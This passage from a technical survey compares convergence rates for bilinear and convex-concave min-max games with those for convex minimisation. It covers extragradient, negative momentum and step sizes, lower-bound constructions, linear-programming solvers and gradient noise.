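x_{t+1} = x_t − ηAy_t − ½(x_t − x_{t−1}), y_{t+1} = y_t + ηAᵀx_{t+1}.

For step sizes η up to 1/σ_max, the theorem gives a factor of 1 − η²σ_min²/4 for the squared distance. Solving for the roots directly gives 1 − (2/9)η²σ_min² for small steps, so the theorem's constant of 1/4 is slightly too large. On the game xy with η = 1, the factor is about 0.76, which is close to the best factor for extragradient, and each player computes only one gradient per step.

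The sign of the best momentum depends on how the eigenvalues are spread in the complex plane, which is why it can differ between minimisation and games. Zhang and Wang (2021), in *On the Suboptimality of Negative Momentum for Minimax Optimization*, consider problems whose eigenvalues fill an ellipse that is symmetric about the real axis and does not contain zero. If the ellipse is wider than it is tall, the best momentum is positive. If it is taller than it is wide, so that rotation dominates, the best momentum is negative. If it is a circle, plain gradient steps are best. This theory concerns simultaneous updates. An ellipse that contains the eigenvalues iσ and −iσ of a bilinear game must also contain zero, which lies halfway between them, so the theory gives no convergent choice of momentum for such games, in agreement with the first row of the table.

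In *Negative Momentum for Convex-Concave Optimization*, Shugart, Wang and Altschuler (2026) proved that alternating updates with negative momentum also work on games that are not bilinear, which had been unclear for years. With momentum β = −½ for both players and step size η = 1/(5L), where L is the smoothness constant of f, the average squared gradient norm over T steps is at most 300L²R²/T on every smooth convex-concave problem whose solution is at distance R from the start. If f is also μ-strongly convex in x and μ-strongly concave in y, the squared distance to the solution after T steps is at most 6(1 − ημ)ᵀR². This second rate is linear, while the first is sublinear, because only the second class of problems has a positive lower bound μ on curvature in both x and y.

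### Bilinear games as least squares

A zero of the field v is also a minimiser of half its squared length,

H(w) = ½‖v(w)‖².

For the objective xᵀAy this is ½‖Ay‖² + ½‖Aᵀx‖², an ordinary least-squares problem in which both players cooperate to make all the gradients small. Its curvatures are the squares σᵢ² of the singular values. Everything known about minimising quadratics now applies. Gradient descent on H with the best constant step size multiplies the distance by at most

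(κ² − 1)/(κ² + 1)

per step, and momentum improves this to about (κ − 1)/(κ + 1) in the long run. For the game xy, H is the round bowl ½(x² + y²), which gradient descent minimises in one step.

The linear rate of a bilinear game is therefore the linear rate of least squares, and σ_min² is the constant in the Polyak-Łojasiewicz inequality for H. The connection with extragradient is just as direct. In a bilinear game Jᵀ = −J, so the gradient of H, which is JᵀJw, equals −J²w. The extragradient step becomes

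w′ = w − ηv(w) − η²∇H(w).

On a bilinear game, an extragradient update combines a simultaneous gradient step of size η with a gradient descent step of size η² on H, half the squared norm of the players' combined gradient. The first step only rotates and expands the distance to the equilibrium, while the second contracts it. Consensus optimisation uses the same combination on general games, with separate step sizes for the two parts.

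Minimising H has drawbacks outside bilinear games. Its gradient, Jᵀv, requires second derivatives. For neural networks, however, Abernethy, Lai and Wibisono (2019) point out in *Last-iterate convergence rates for min-max optimization* that computing this product takes only about as much work as two gradient computations. A more serious problem is that H is zero wherever the gradients vanish, even if the point is not an equilibrium. For a single player with loss −x²/2, H is x²/2, so descending it leads to the maximum of the loss. Abernethy and colleagues therefore assume that every point with zero gradients is a solution, which is true of convex-concave problems.

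### Negative step sizes

Shugart and Altschuler (2025) showed in *Negative Stepsizes Make Gradient-Descent-Ascent Converge* that gradient descent-ascent converges on xy with suitable step sizes, without the extra gradients or momentum long thought necessary.

Let x use step size α and y use step size β, so that x′ = x − αy and y′ = y + βx. This step multiplies the area of any region of the plane by 1 + αβ. If both step sizes are non-negative, or if they are always equal, the area never shrinks, so the method cannot bring a whole region of starting points to the solution. The step sizes must therefore sometimes be negative and must differ between the players. Constant step sizes of opposite signs also fail because one eigenvalue, 1 + √|αβ|, is above 1, so the step sizes must also vary over time.

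The simplest schedule that works repeats a pair of steps. The first uses α = h and β = −h, and the second uses α = −h and β = h:

- after the first step: x − hy and y − hx
- after the second step: (1 − h²)x and (1 − h²)y

In the first step both players move down the slope of the objective, and in the second both move up it. Over the two steps, the terms of first order in h cancel, leaving a pull of order h² towards the solution. A single step can still increase the distance to the solution. From (1, −1) with h = ½, the first step leads to (1.5, −1.5) and the second to (0.75, −0.75). Shugart and Altschuler call this pattern a slingshot and compare it to parallel parking, where driving forwards and then backwards at different angles moves the car sideways.

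In a general bilinear game, the pair of steps is exactly one step of gradient descent on H, with step size h². That turns the choice of h into the choice of step sizes for a quadratic. The slingshot schedule for 2T steps takes its values of h² from T of Young's Chebyshev steps, and the distance after 2T steps is at most

2qᵀ/(1 + q²ᵀ) times the starting distance, where q = (κ − 1)/(κ + 1).

This takes on the order of κ ln(1/ε) steps. Shugart and Altschuler write the rate with a square root because they define the condition number as σ_max²/σ_min². The next section explains why no first-order method can guarantee a faster rate.

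For κ = 100, with the step sizes given above, the methods compare as follows:

| Method | Approximate factor for the distance, per step | Steps per further digit |
|---|---|---|
| Extragradient | 1 − 1/(4κ²) | 92,000 |
| Optimistic gradient | 1 − 1/(8κ²) | 184,000 |
| Alternating, negative momentum, η = 1/σ_max | 1 − 1/(9κ²) | 207,000 |
| Gradient descent on H | 1 − 2/κ² | 11,500 |
| Slingshot, best constant h | 1 − 1/κ² | 23,000 |
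| Slingshot, Chebyshev steps | 1 − 1/κ | 230 |

Extragradient and the optimistic method need the same number of queries here, although their step counts differ. Better tuning would change the first three rows by a small factor, but they would remain of order κ². All six rates are linear, yet the slowest method takes 900 times as many steps as the fastest.

The schedule for bilinear games fails when the gradients are not linear. For smooth convex-concave problems, Shugart and Altschuler use a variant in which only one player, chosen at random, updates in the second step of each pair. This variant brings the squared gradient norm of the best iterate below ε in order 1/ε steps, as extragradient does. Running it requires knowing which variables belong to the minimising player, since it treats the two players differently.

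### Games that are bilinear enough

Suppose each player also has a term of its own, so the objective is f(x) + c xᵀy − h(y), where f and h are smooth and convex and c measures the strength of the coupling. If c = 0, the players solve two separate minimisation problems, and Nesterov's bound rules out a single linear rate for all such f and h. Abernethy and colleagues asked how strong the coupling must be to restore such a rate.

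Their argument extends the least-squares view to gradients that are not linear. The gradient of H is still Jᵀv, where J now varies from point to point. If the singular values of J are at least γ everywhere, then

‖∇H(w)‖² = ‖Jᵀv‖² ≥ γ²‖v‖² = 2γ²H(w).

This is the Polyak-Łojasiewicz inequality for H, so gradient descent on H converges linearly even if H is not convex. We still need to find games in which J has such a lower bound.

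Abernethy and colleagues call a game sufficiently bilinear if the coupling outweighs each player's own curvature. When neither player has a guaranteed minimum curvature, the condition is

s⁴ > 4L²S²,

where the singular values of the coupling block lie between s and S, and L bounds the size of each player's own curvature. For the coupling c xᵀy, both s and S equal c, so any c above 2L will do. Their own example has c = 3L. If f and h are also quadratic, their theorem guarantees that each step removes at least 15% of ‖v‖², although neither player need be strongly convex.

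The condition is sufficient but not necessary. When the objective is linear in y, the same paper proves a linear rate for any coupling whose singular values have a positive lower bound, though the rate is slower when the coupling is weaker.

Extragradient adapts to whichever kind of conditioning is better. Azizian and colleagues consider monotone games, for which (v(w) − v(w′))ᵀ(w − w′) ≥ μ‖w − w′‖² with μ possibly zero; convex-concave games are an example. If v changes by at most L times the distance moved and the singular values of J are at least γ, then with η up to 1/(4L) each step multiplies the squared distance by at most

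1 − ημ − (7/16)η²γ².

The μ term alone gives the usual rate for strongly monotone games, and the γ term alone gives a rate for bilinear ones. On the game (ε/2)x² + xy − (ε/2)y² with ε = 0.001, a guarantee based only on μ has a factor of about 1 − ε/4, or about 9,200 steps to divide the squared distance by ten. Azizian and colleagues also account for the rotation, through the γ term, and get a factor of about 1 − 1/64, or 146 steps.

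### Games on polytopes

Many bilinear games restrict the players' choices. In a matrix game such as rock-paper-scissors, x and y are lists of probabilities, and the objective xᵀGy is the expected payment from one player to the other. The equilibrium can lie on the boundary of the allowed choices, where the gradients are not zero, so the rate no longer depends only on the singular values of G.

Wei, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Linear Last-Iterate Convergence in Constrained Saddle-Point Optimization*, analyse the optimistic gradient method with a projection back onto the allowed set after each move. They replace the floor on singular values with a condition that takes the boundary into account. From any allowed point z with nearest equilibrium z*, there must be another allowed point z′ such that

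v(z)ᵀ(z − z′)/‖z − z′‖ ≥ C‖z − z*‖

for some fixed C above zero. In other words, some permitted direction must still offer an improvement at least proportional to the distance from equilibrium. Under this condition the squared distance to the equilibria is at most 64(1 + c)⁻ᵗ times its starting value after t steps, where c is the smaller of ½ and 16η²C²/81.

Every bilinear game in which each player chooses from a polytope, a bounded set with flat faces, satisfies the condition, even if it has many equilibria. Wei and colleagues show that the flat faces matter by constructing a bilinear game with a curved boundary in which the squared distance shrinks no faster than order 1/t². In their tests on random 32 × 32 matrix games, the error of the optimistic method eventually followed a straight line on a logarithmic scale, as expected for a linear rate.

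Fixing the shape of the allowed set guarantees a linear rate for each game, but C depends on the game and can be arbitrarily close to zero. For example, in the game with objective x₁y₁ + εx₂y₂ and all four variables between −1 and 1, the second pair rotates ε times as fast as the first. With a step size suited to the first pair, the second pair's linear rate is of order ε², which becomes arbitrarily slow as ε shrinks.

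Linear programming puts these rates to practical use. To minimise cᵀx subject to Ax ≥ b and x ≥ 0, one can introduce a price for each violated constraint and solve

min over x ≥ 0, max over y ≥ 0 of cᵀx + yᵀ(b − Ax).

If x violates a constraint, the maximising player can increase that constraint's multiplier without limit, so x satisfies every constraint at the solution. Apart from the linear terms, this is a bilinear game on sets with flat faces. *PDLP* (Applegate, Díaz and colleagues, 2025) solves it with the primal-dual hybrid gradient method, which alternates the updates but updates y using the extrapolated point 2x_{k+1} − x_k instead of x_{k+1}. On the unconstrained game xy, this change makes the iterates converge instead of moving around an ellipse forever. In the long run, their squared distance from the solution is multiplied by 1 − η² per step.

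Applegate and colleagues credit Lu and Yang with proving that the method converges linearly on linear programmes, and add restarts to make the linear rate faster. They tested their solver on eleven problems with between 125 million and 6.3 billion non-zero coefficients, and it brought eight to within 1% of optimality in six days on one machine. The interior-point method of Gurobi, a leading commercial solver, solved three and ran out of memory on the rest, though it aims for much higher accuracy. First-order steps need only matrix-vector products. Lu and Yang (2025), in *An Overview of GPU-based First-Order Methods for Linear Programming and Extensions*, measured how much graphics processors speed up these products and found that the gain grows with problem size, a pattern they did not find for the factorisations inside interior-point methods. *On the Relationships among GPU-Accelerated First-Order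 Methods for Solving Linear Programming* (2025) reports that versions for graphics processors now compete with commercial solvers on large benchmarks.

The rate still depends on the conditioning of the programme. According to Applegate and colleagues, the method first identifies which variables are at their bounds and only then converges at a faster linear rate. The first stage can be long when the programme is nearly degenerate, meaning that a small change in the data would change which variables are at their bounds. Stopping early can also leave a large error. On a model of the Irish electricity grid, another first-order solver, SCS, stopped after 40 seconds at its default tolerance of 10⁻⁴ with an objective value more than 13% from the true optimum. With a tolerance of 10⁻⁸, it had not finished after an hour.

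## Lower bounds for games and a like-for-like comparison

The linear rates in the last section are guarantees for particular methods. A fair comparison between games and minimisation also requires lower bounds, and a condition number that means the same thing for both. The condition number that researchers long used for min-max problems is unsuitable for this comparison because it is infinite for every bilinear game.

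### A condition number that includes the coupling

Consider the min-max problem with objective

½xᵀS₁x + xᵀMy − ½yᵀS₂y

plus linear terms. The first player's curvatures, which are the eigenvalues of S₁, lie between μ₁ and L₁, and the second player's, the eigenvalues of S₂, lie between μ₂ and L₂. The singular values of the coupling matrix M lie between μ₁₂ and L₁₂. The usual guarantees, such as one that Chambolle and Pock published in 2011, depend on the ratio

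κ_old = L₁₂/√(μ₁μ₂).

In a bilinear game, μ₁ and μ₂ are zero, so the ratio is infinite and the guarantee is vacuous. Extragradient and alternating negative momentum still converge linearly on these games.

Ibrahim and colleagues therefore looked for a lower bound first and took the condition number from it. Their first bound says that for any positive μ₁, μ₂ and L₁₂ there is a problem on which, after t steps,

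‖w_t − w*‖ ≥ (1 − 2/(√(κ_old² + 1) + 1))^{t+1} ‖w₀ − w*‖.

The lower bound covers methods that make up to two gradient queries per step, such as extragradient. As μ₁ and μ₂ go to zero, the bound's factor approaches 1, which seems to rule out a linear rate in the bilinear limit. Negative momentum seems to contradict this, because its factor for the squared distance on bilinear games, 1 − μ₁₂²/(4L₁₂²), does not depend on μ₁ or μ₂.

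Both results are correct. The hard problem behind the first bound has μ₁₂ = 0, meaning that its coupling has singular values arbitrarily close to zero. The guarantee for negative momentum assumes that μ₁₂ is positive. The old ratio does not include μ₁₂, so it is the same in both cases.

The improved bound of Ibrahim and colleagues holds μ₁₂ fixed. With

κ = √((L₁₂² + μ₁μ₂)/(μ₁₂² + μ₁μ₂)),

there is a problem on which every method of the same kind satisfies

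‖w_t − w*‖ ≥ (1 − 2/(κ + 1))^{t+1} ‖w₀ − w*‖.

For a bilinear game, this κ is L₁₂/μ₁₂, the ratio σ_max/σ_min of the last section. More generally, when S₁ and S₂ are multiples of the identity, as in the hard problem, each singular value σ of M produces a pair of eigenvalues of the Jacobian with product μ₁μ₂ + σ². If the coupling is strong enough to make the pair complex, both eigenvalues have size √(μ₁μ₂ + σ²), and κ is the ratio of the largest size to the smallest.

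For L₁₂ = 1 and μ₁₂ = 0.1, the two bounds behave as follows when the players' own curvature fades:

| μ₁ = μ₂ | κ_old | Factor in the first bound | κ | Factor in the improved bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.819 | 7.1 | 0.753 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.980 | 9.95 | 0.817 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 0.998 | 10 | 0.818 |
| 0 | infinite | 1 | 10 | 0.818 |

The first bound applies to classes with no lower limit on the coupling, so it does not restrict what a method can do when μ₁₂ is known to be 0.1.

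### A chain for two players

The proof uses a chain, as Nesterov's does, and the bilinear case is short enough to give here. Let a = (σ_max + σ_min)/2 and b = (σ_max − σ_min)/2. Each player has infinitely many variables, and the objective is

−a y[1] + Σ y[i](a x[i] − b x[i−1]), with x[0] = 0.

The singular values of the coupling lie between a − b = σ_min and a + b = σ_max. At the solution the gradient with respect to each y[i] is zero, which gives x*[1] = 1 and x*[i] = q x*[i−1], where

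q = b/a = (κ − 1)/(κ + 1).

The gradients with respect to x are zero only if each y[i+1] is a/b times y[i]. Such a sequence grows without limit unless every term is zero, so y* = 0.

Suppose a method starts at zero. The first gradient is non-zero only in y[1]. Once y[1] has moved, x[1] has a non-zero gradient too. After x[1] comes y[2], and after y[2] comes x[2]. Each new coordinate of x takes two queries, because the information has to pass through the other player. After 2k queries x has at most k non-zero coordinates, and the remaining ones hold a fraction q²ᵏ of the squared length of the solution. Hence

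‖w_{2k} − w*‖ ≥ qᵏ ‖w₀ − w*‖,

and reducing the distance to a fraction ε takes about κ ln(1/ε) queries when κ is large.

The argument relies only on each coordinate staying at zero until its gradient is non-zero, so the lower bound still holds when the players use different or negative step sizes. It therefore applies to the slingshot schedule with Chebyshev steps, whose guarantee is less than twice the lower bound. With alternating updates, each player responds to the other's latest move, so the method can reach one new coordinate of x per step, but this saves at most half of the steps.

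### A bound for finitely many variables

A bound proved with an infinite chain does not directly apply to problems with finitely many variables. Ibrahim and colleagues looked for finite games that violate the bound and found none. They also proved a separate bound that needs no infinite chain and allows any number of players.

It extends the argument of Arjevani and colleagues for methods that compute each iterate from the previous p by a fixed linear rule. The factor ρ by which the error shrinks per step obeys the same limit as in minimisation,

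ρ ≥ (κ^{1/p} − 1)/(κ^{1/p} + 1),

where κ is now the ratio of the largest to the smallest size of the Jacobian's eigenvalues. Nothing in the proof requires the eigenvalues to be real, which is why it works for games. When the coupling is strong compared with the difference between the players' curvatures, the bound also yields an explicit condition number for min-max problems,

κ = √((L₁L₂ + L₁₂²)/(μ₁μ₂ + μ₁₂²)),

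which now includes the players' largest curvatures as well as their smallest.

This generality makes the bound weak. For p = 1 it covers only simultaneous gradient descent, and it gives a lower bound of order κ steps on a bilinear game, where the method diverges. For p = 2 the lower bound is of order √κ, although the chain shows that order κ is necessary in infinite dimension. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that the bound is weak because the inequality has to hold for every quadratic game, including games in which the players do not interact and each solves an ordinary minimisation problem. The proof also assumes that the coefficient acting as the step size is a single number, which excludes extragradient.

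### Methods as polynomials

A bound that uses only the sizes of the eigenvalues misses their direction in the complex plane. Azizian, Scieur and colleagues (2020), in *Accelerating Smooth Games by Manipulating Spectral Shapes*, take the direction into account by treating methods as polynomials. If the field is linear, v(w) = J(w − w*), a gradient step of size η multiplies the error by I − ηJ. More generally, after t queries any span method has the error

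w_t − w* = p_t(J)(w₀ − w*),

where p_t is a polynomial of degree at most t with real coefficients and p_t(0) = 1. The method multiplies the error along an eigenvector by p_t(λ), where λ is the eigenvalue. To design a method for a class of problems is thus to find a polynomial that equals 1 at zero and is as small as possible wherever the eigenvalues may lie.

Three sets of eigenvalues have simple answers. In the table below, κ is the ratio of the largest eigenvalue size to the smallest. The last column shows how many queries it takes to divide the error by a million when the sizes range from 10⁻⁴ to 1.

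| Where the eigenvalues may lie | Problems of this kind | Best factor per query | Queries for κ = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A segment of the positive real axis | strongly convex minimisation | (√κ − 1)/(√κ + 1) | about 700 |
| A disc with that segment as its diameter | some strongly monotone games | (κ − 1)/(κ + 1) | about 69,000 |
| Two segments of the imaginary axis | bilinear games | √((κ − 1)/(κ + 1)) | about 140,000 |

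On the real segment the best polynomials are Chebyshev's, which also give Young's step sizes for quadratics.

The answer for the imaginary segments follows from the answer for the real one. At λ = iσ, the even powers in a real polynomial give a real number and the odd powers an imaginary one, so dropping the odd powers cannot increase |p_t(iσ)|. It also leaves p_t(0) = 1. The remaining terms form a polynomial in σ² of half the degree. The values of σ² fill a real segment whose ends have the ratio κ², and the best factor per degree there is (κ − 1)/(κ + 1). Each degree in σ² takes two queries, so the best factor per query is the square root of this, which agrees with the result for the two-player chain.

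Plain gradient descent is the best method on the disc. Let the disc have centre c and radius r. Zero lies at distance c from the centre, so a polynomial of degree t whose size is at most m on the disc has size at most m(c/r)ᵗ at zero. Since p_t(0) = 1, m must be at least (r/c)ᵗ. Gradient descent with step size 1/c attains this bound.

The three lower bounds hold for methods that fix their coefficients in advance from the set of possible eigenvalues. The bilinear one is attainable. Azizian and colleagues apply heavy ball to

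(v(w − ηv(w)) − v(w))/η,

which on a bilinear game is the gradient of H, the half squared norm of v, without any second derivatives. Each step makes two queries and multiplies the distance by (κ − 1)/(κ + 1) in the long run. On games that are not bilinear, the same rate holds near a solution if the eigenvalues there are imaginary.

Extragradient, at order κ², is much slower than this limit because it applies the same polynomial at every step. For κ = 10,000 and the step size 1/(√2 σ_max), it takes about 11 billion queries to divide the error by a million, instead of 140,000. In their earlier analysis of extragradient, Azizian and colleagues proved that adding more trial steps to each update brings no significant improvement. Varying the steps or adding a suitable form of momentum does help. With momentum, extragradient can reach order κ, but only if the trial step is about κ² times as large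 as the update step, which makes it hard to tune.

### Curvature and rotation together

In a μ-strongly monotone game whose field v changes by at most L times the distance moved, the eigenvalues of the Jacobian have real part at least μ and absolute value at most L. The region of the complex plane that satisfies these two conditions contains the disc whose diameter is the segment from μ to L. The lower bound for the disc therefore applies to the whole class, so no method with coefficients fixed in advance can guarantee fewer than order κ ln(1/ε) queries, where κ = L/μ. Extragradient attains this order. Momentum reduces κ to √κ in strongly convex minimisation, but it cannot do this for strongly monotone games in general.

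Convergence slows less when the rotation is small. Azizian and colleagues widen the real segment of eigenvalues into a thin ellipse, for which momentum with the right coefficients is optimal. As long as the imaginary parts stay below about √(μL), the number of queries remains of order √κ. With L = 1 and μ = 10⁻⁴, the best methods take about 700 queries to divide the error by a million when all eigenvalues are real, 1,700 when the imaginary parts reach 0.01, 14,000 when they reach 0.1, and 69,000 on the full disc.

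Methods that also use second derivatives can avoid the limit for strongly monotone games. Azizian and colleagues add momentum to consensus optimisation, which combines v with the gradient of H. If the singular values of the Jacobian at the solution lie between γ and L, the method needs order L/γ steps near the solution. In a strongly monotone game, γ is at least μ and can be much larger when the players interact strongly, so the method sometimes needs far fewer steps than the limit.

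### Games without a floor

All the rates so far in this section assume that the eigenvalues' magnitudes stay above a fixed positive constant. Without that assumption, convergence on bilinear games becomes slow in the same way as on Nesterov's chains.

*Lower complexity bounds of first-order methods for convex-concave bilinear saddle-point problems* (Ouyang and Xu, 2018) gives an example. Let D be the difference matrix, so that the first component of Dx is x[1] and each later component i is x[i] − x[i−1]. The objective is yᵀ(Dx − **1**), where **1** is the vector of n ones. The second player, who chooses y, can gain whenever any component of Dx differs from 1, so the solution is the staircase x* = (1, 2, …, n), with y* = 0.

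The largest singular value of D is at most 2. D maps the staircase, which has length √(n(n + 1)(2n + 1)/6), to the list of ones, which has length √n. The smallest singular value is therefore at most the second length divided by the first, which is about 1.73/n for large n. The inverse of D has n(n + 1)/2 ones, on and below the diagonal, and zeros above, so it stretches no vector by more than a factor of √(n(n + 1)/2). The smallest singular value is therefore at least √(2/(n(n + 1))), or about 1.41/n. The condition number thus grows in proportion to n, and is about 128 for n = 100.

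Each of these games has a linear rate, but over n queries the best convergence factor for imaginary eigenvalues reduces the distance only to about 46% of its starting value, however large n is. So no single linear rate holds for all of them.

The same game gives the sublinear lower bound. With all variables at zero, every component of y has the same gradient. After the first step the components of y are still equal, and their effects on x cancel everywhere except at x[n], the top stair. Information then travels down the staircase by one stair for every two queries. Let n = 2k. After 2k queries the lower k stairs have not moved, so k of the components of Dx − 1 are still −1 and the residual ‖Dx − 1‖ is at least √k. The starting distance R is about √(8k³/3), which makes the residual at least about 0.61R/k. If the second player may choose any y of length up to R_y, its best response earns R_y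 times the residual, and the duality gap is at least about

0.61RR_y/k.

This is order 1/k, against 1/k² for the function gap in smooth convex minimisation. Ouyang and Xu prove a bound that is not limited to span methods. The objective may now include a smooth convex function f of x, with smoothness constant L_f. The matrix A is the coupling, ‖A‖ its largest singular value, and the players choose from balls of radius R_x and R_y. As long as the number of queries t is below roughly a quarter of the number of variables, some problem leaves every deterministic first-order method with a duality gap of at least

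L_f R_x²/(16(4t + 9)²) + 0.85‖A‖R_x R_y/(4t + 9).

The first term comes from minimising f and falls like 1/t², while the second comes from the coupling and falls more slowly, like 1/t. With all constants equal to 1 and t = 1,000, the first term is 4 × 10⁻⁹ and the second is 2 × 10⁻⁴.

Strong convexity for one player does not restore a linear rate. If f is μ-strongly convex but the second player has no curvature and the singular values of the coupling matrix have no positive lower bound, Ouyang and Xu's lower bound is of order 1/t². This also limits minimisation under constraints Ax = b, because a method that cannot project onto the constraints has to treat them as a second player. Even when f is strongly convex, the squared distance to the solution then has a lower bound of order 1/t², whereas the rate would be linear without constraints.

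Nemirovski proved a lower bound of order 1/k for smooth convex-concave problems in 2004, and extragradient matches it. *Solving Convex-Concave Problems with Õ(ε^{−4/(3p+1)}) pth-Order Oracle Complexity* (2026) treats the first-order case as settled, with order L/ε queries needed to reach an error of ε. The best known upper and lower bounds still differ only for methods that use second or higher derivatives.

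### The same comparison in one measure

The rates 1/k and 1/k² above refer to different errors, which explains part of the contrast between games and minimisation. If one player minimised ½‖Dx − 1‖² instead, the function gap would be half the squared residual, so a residual of order 1/k would count as an error of order 1/k². In the game, the second player multiplies the residual by y, so the same residual counts as an error of order 1/k.

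The contrast remains when both sides use the gradient norm, as a standard trick shows. The trick adds to each player's loss δ/2 times the squared distance of that player's variables from their starting values. If the original problem has a solution at distance R from the start, the original gradients have norm at most δR at the solution of the new problem. With δ = ε/(2R), an accurate enough solution of the new problem therefore meets a gradient-norm target of ε.

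The new problem has a floor, and its condition number κ is about L/δ = 2LR/ε. A minimisation method with momentum needs on the order of √(LR/ε) queries, and a method for monotone games needs on the order of LR/ε, up to a logarithmic factor in each case. For LR = 1 and ε = 10⁻⁴, κ is 20,000 and √κ is about 141. Solving for the error gives a gradient norm after k queries of order 1/k² for minimisation and 1/k for games. The difference between these rates on problems without a floor therefore comes from the difference between √κ and κ on problems with one.

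### Averages, last iterates and anchoring

Extragradient's order 1/k for the duality gap belongs to the average of its iterates. Golowich, Pattathil and colleagues (2020), in *Last Iterate is Slower than Averaged Iterate*, proved that the gap at the last iterate can be as large as order 1/√T after T steps. (With unbounded players, they compute the gap over balls around the solution whose radius D is the starting distance.)

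The slow cases are again bilinear games with small singular values, such as the objective νxy with ν between 0 and 1. Each extragradient step rotates the point (x, y) around the solution by an angle of about ην and multiplies its squared distance from the solution by 1 − η²ν² + η⁴ν⁴. If ν = 1/(η√T), the point is still at about 61% of its starting distance after T steps, and since the gap is proportional to ν times the distance, the gap is of order 1/√T. Over those T steps the point rotates through about √T radians. Positions on opposite sides of the solution cancel in the average, so the average is much closer to the solution than any single iterate.

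For T = 10,000, η = ½ and ν = 0.02, starting from (1, 0), the gap is 0.017 at the last iterate and 0.00016 at the average. After 200,000 steps on the same game, the last iterate is closer to the solution, at a distance of about 0.00005 compared with about 0.0005 for the average, because the average still includes the early iterates and so cannot converge linearly. If ν is bounded below by a positive constant, the last iterate is eventually better, but the average has the better guarantee over all ν.

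The lower bound of Golowich and colleagues covers every method that repeats one fixed polynomial step. If the polynomial has degree d, some bilinear game has a gap of at least LD²/(d√(20T)) at the last iterate, and some bilinear game has a squared gradient norm of at least L²D²/(20Td²). For extragradient, d is 2. *Tight last-iterate convergence rates for no-regret learning in multi-player games* (Golowich, Pattathil and Daskalakis, 2020) shows that the optimistic gradient method converges at the same 1/√T rate in smooth monotone games with any number of players, and that no method in a wider class with constant coefficients and a fixed memory can improve on this rate. Similarly, Arjevani and Shamir showed that minimisation methods whose constant coefficients depend only on L cannot beat 1/k on smooth convex functions.

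These two papers prove their upper bounds under the extra assumption that the Jacobian changes at a limited rate. Gorbunov, Loizou and Gidel (2022), in *Extragradient Method*, removed this assumption for extragradient, with a proof they found with the help of computer searches for worst cases. They show that the squared gradient norm at the last iterate is of order 1/T. This is equivalent to a rate of 1/√T for the norm, and the gap shrinks at that rate too, because it is at most √2 D times the norm.

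Anchored methods do better. At step k, they also pull the players back towards their starting point, with a weight that falls like 1/k. Gorbunov and colleagues credit Yoon and Ryu with an anchored extragradient method whose squared gradient norm at the last iterate is of order 1/T², and with proving that no first-order method can improve this order on monotone games with a Lipschitz field.

| Output after T steps | Duality gap | Squared gradient norm |
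|---|---|---|
| Extragradient, average | 1/T | – |
| Extragradient, last iterate | 1/√T | 1/T |
| Anchored extragradient, last iterate | 1/T | 1/T² |

An anchored method thus reaches at its last iterate the order that extragradient reaches only by averaging.

### Minimisation and games side by side

For problems with a floor, the table gives the number of queries needed to reduce the distance to a fraction ε of its initial value, leaving out the factor ln(1/ε). For problems without a floor, it gives the function gap (for minimisation) or the duality gap (for games) after k queries. The simple method is gradient descent with a constant step for minimisation and the last iterate of extragradient for games.

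| Problem class | Floor | Best possible order | Simple method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly convex functions | κ = L/μ | √κ | κ |
| Strongly monotone games | κ = L/μ | κ | κ |
| Bilinear games | κ = σ_max/σ_min | κ | κ² |
| Smooth convex functions | none | 1/k² | 1/k |
| Smooth convex-concave problems | none | 1/k | 1/√k |

The iteration counts for bilinear games, κ and κ², are the squares of those for strongly convex functions, √κ and κ, because the least-squares problem equivalent to the game has condition number κ².

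### Are games easier?

Games are harder than minimisation when both classes have a floor or both lack one. With a floor and κ = 10,000, dividing the error by a million takes about 700 queries for minimisation and 140,000 for bilinear games. Without a floor, the rates are of order 1/k² for minimisation and 1/k for games. Bilinear games converge linearly without curvature for either player, while smooth convex functions allow only 1/k². But that compares the third row of the table with the fourth, where only the games have a floor.

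Nor could games as a whole be easier, because they include minimisation. For any smooth convex f, the problem

min over x, max over y of f(x) − (L/2)y²

is smooth and convex-concave, and its duality gap is f(x) − f* + (L/2)y². A method that guaranteed a faster rate than 1/k² on all smooth convex-concave problems would guarantee it for f as well, which Nesterov's theorem rules out.

The claim is partly true because a coupling can supply a floor that the players' own losses lack, as in the sufficiently bilinear games of Abernethy and colleagues. The benefit shrinks with the coupling's smallest singular value, which in the staircase game is about 0.016 for n = 100 and 0.0016 for n = 1,000.

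## Choosing an optimiser when training has one objective

Nesterov's 1/k² bound assumes many variables, exact gradients and a convex function, and its shortest proof also assumes that the method stays in the span of its gradients. Neural network training usually satisfies only the assumption of many variables.

The theorem applies only when there are at least twice as many variables as steps. In *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025) trained a model with 720 million parameters for up to 48,000 steps, which is 15,000 parameters per step. They also trained a model with 124 million parameters for about a million steps, which is still 121 parameters per step. The linear rates for low-dimensional problems are of no use with so many variables.

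### Noisy gradients

A training loss is an average over examples. Computing its exact gradient requires a pass over the whole data set, so in practice each step uses a random batch's gradient, which is correct on average but noisy.

Gradient noise slows convergence even on the easiest functions. Let f(x) = ½(x − m)², and suppose that a query at x returns x − z, where z is a fresh random draw with mean m and variance s². With exact gradients, one step of size 1 reaches the minimum. With noisy gradients, the only information about m comes from the values of z, and averaging T of them leaves an expected gap of s²/(2T). This rate is sublinear even though the condition number is 1, the best possible. When noise does not fade near the solution, a bounded condition number therefore no longer guarantees a linear rate.

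Agarwal, Bartlett and colleagues (2010), in *Information-theoretic lower bounds on the oracle complexity of convex optimization*, proved similar lower bounds for every method that queries noisy gradients. If the noisy gradients have a root-mean-square size of at most G, the error after T queries on a ball of radius 1 is at least of order G/√T for convex functions and G²/(μT) for μ-strongly convex functions. Stochastic gradient descent (gradient descent with noisy gradients) matches the first bound up to a constant factor and comes within a logarithmic factor of the second.

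The proof turns optimisation into guessing the biases of coins, and one coin is enough to show the idea. On the segment from −1 to 1, the function f(x) is either −2δx or 2δx. Each query is a coin toss that returns a slope of −1 or +1, with the correct sign having probability ½ + δ. A method that ends on the wrong side of 0 has an error of at least 2δ. Telling the two possible biases apart takes about 1/δ² tosses, so T queries leave an error of order 1/√T. The bound therefore holds even for a perfectly smooth function of one variable.

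These bounds limit what momentum can do. For smooth convex functions with noise of standard deviation s, the best possible guarantee is of order

LR²/T² + sR/√T.

The first term is Nesterov's lower bound, and the second comes from the noise. Accelerated gradient descent with suitably small steps attains both terms. Without momentum, the first term becomes LR²/T and the second stays the same, so momentum helps only while the first term is larger.

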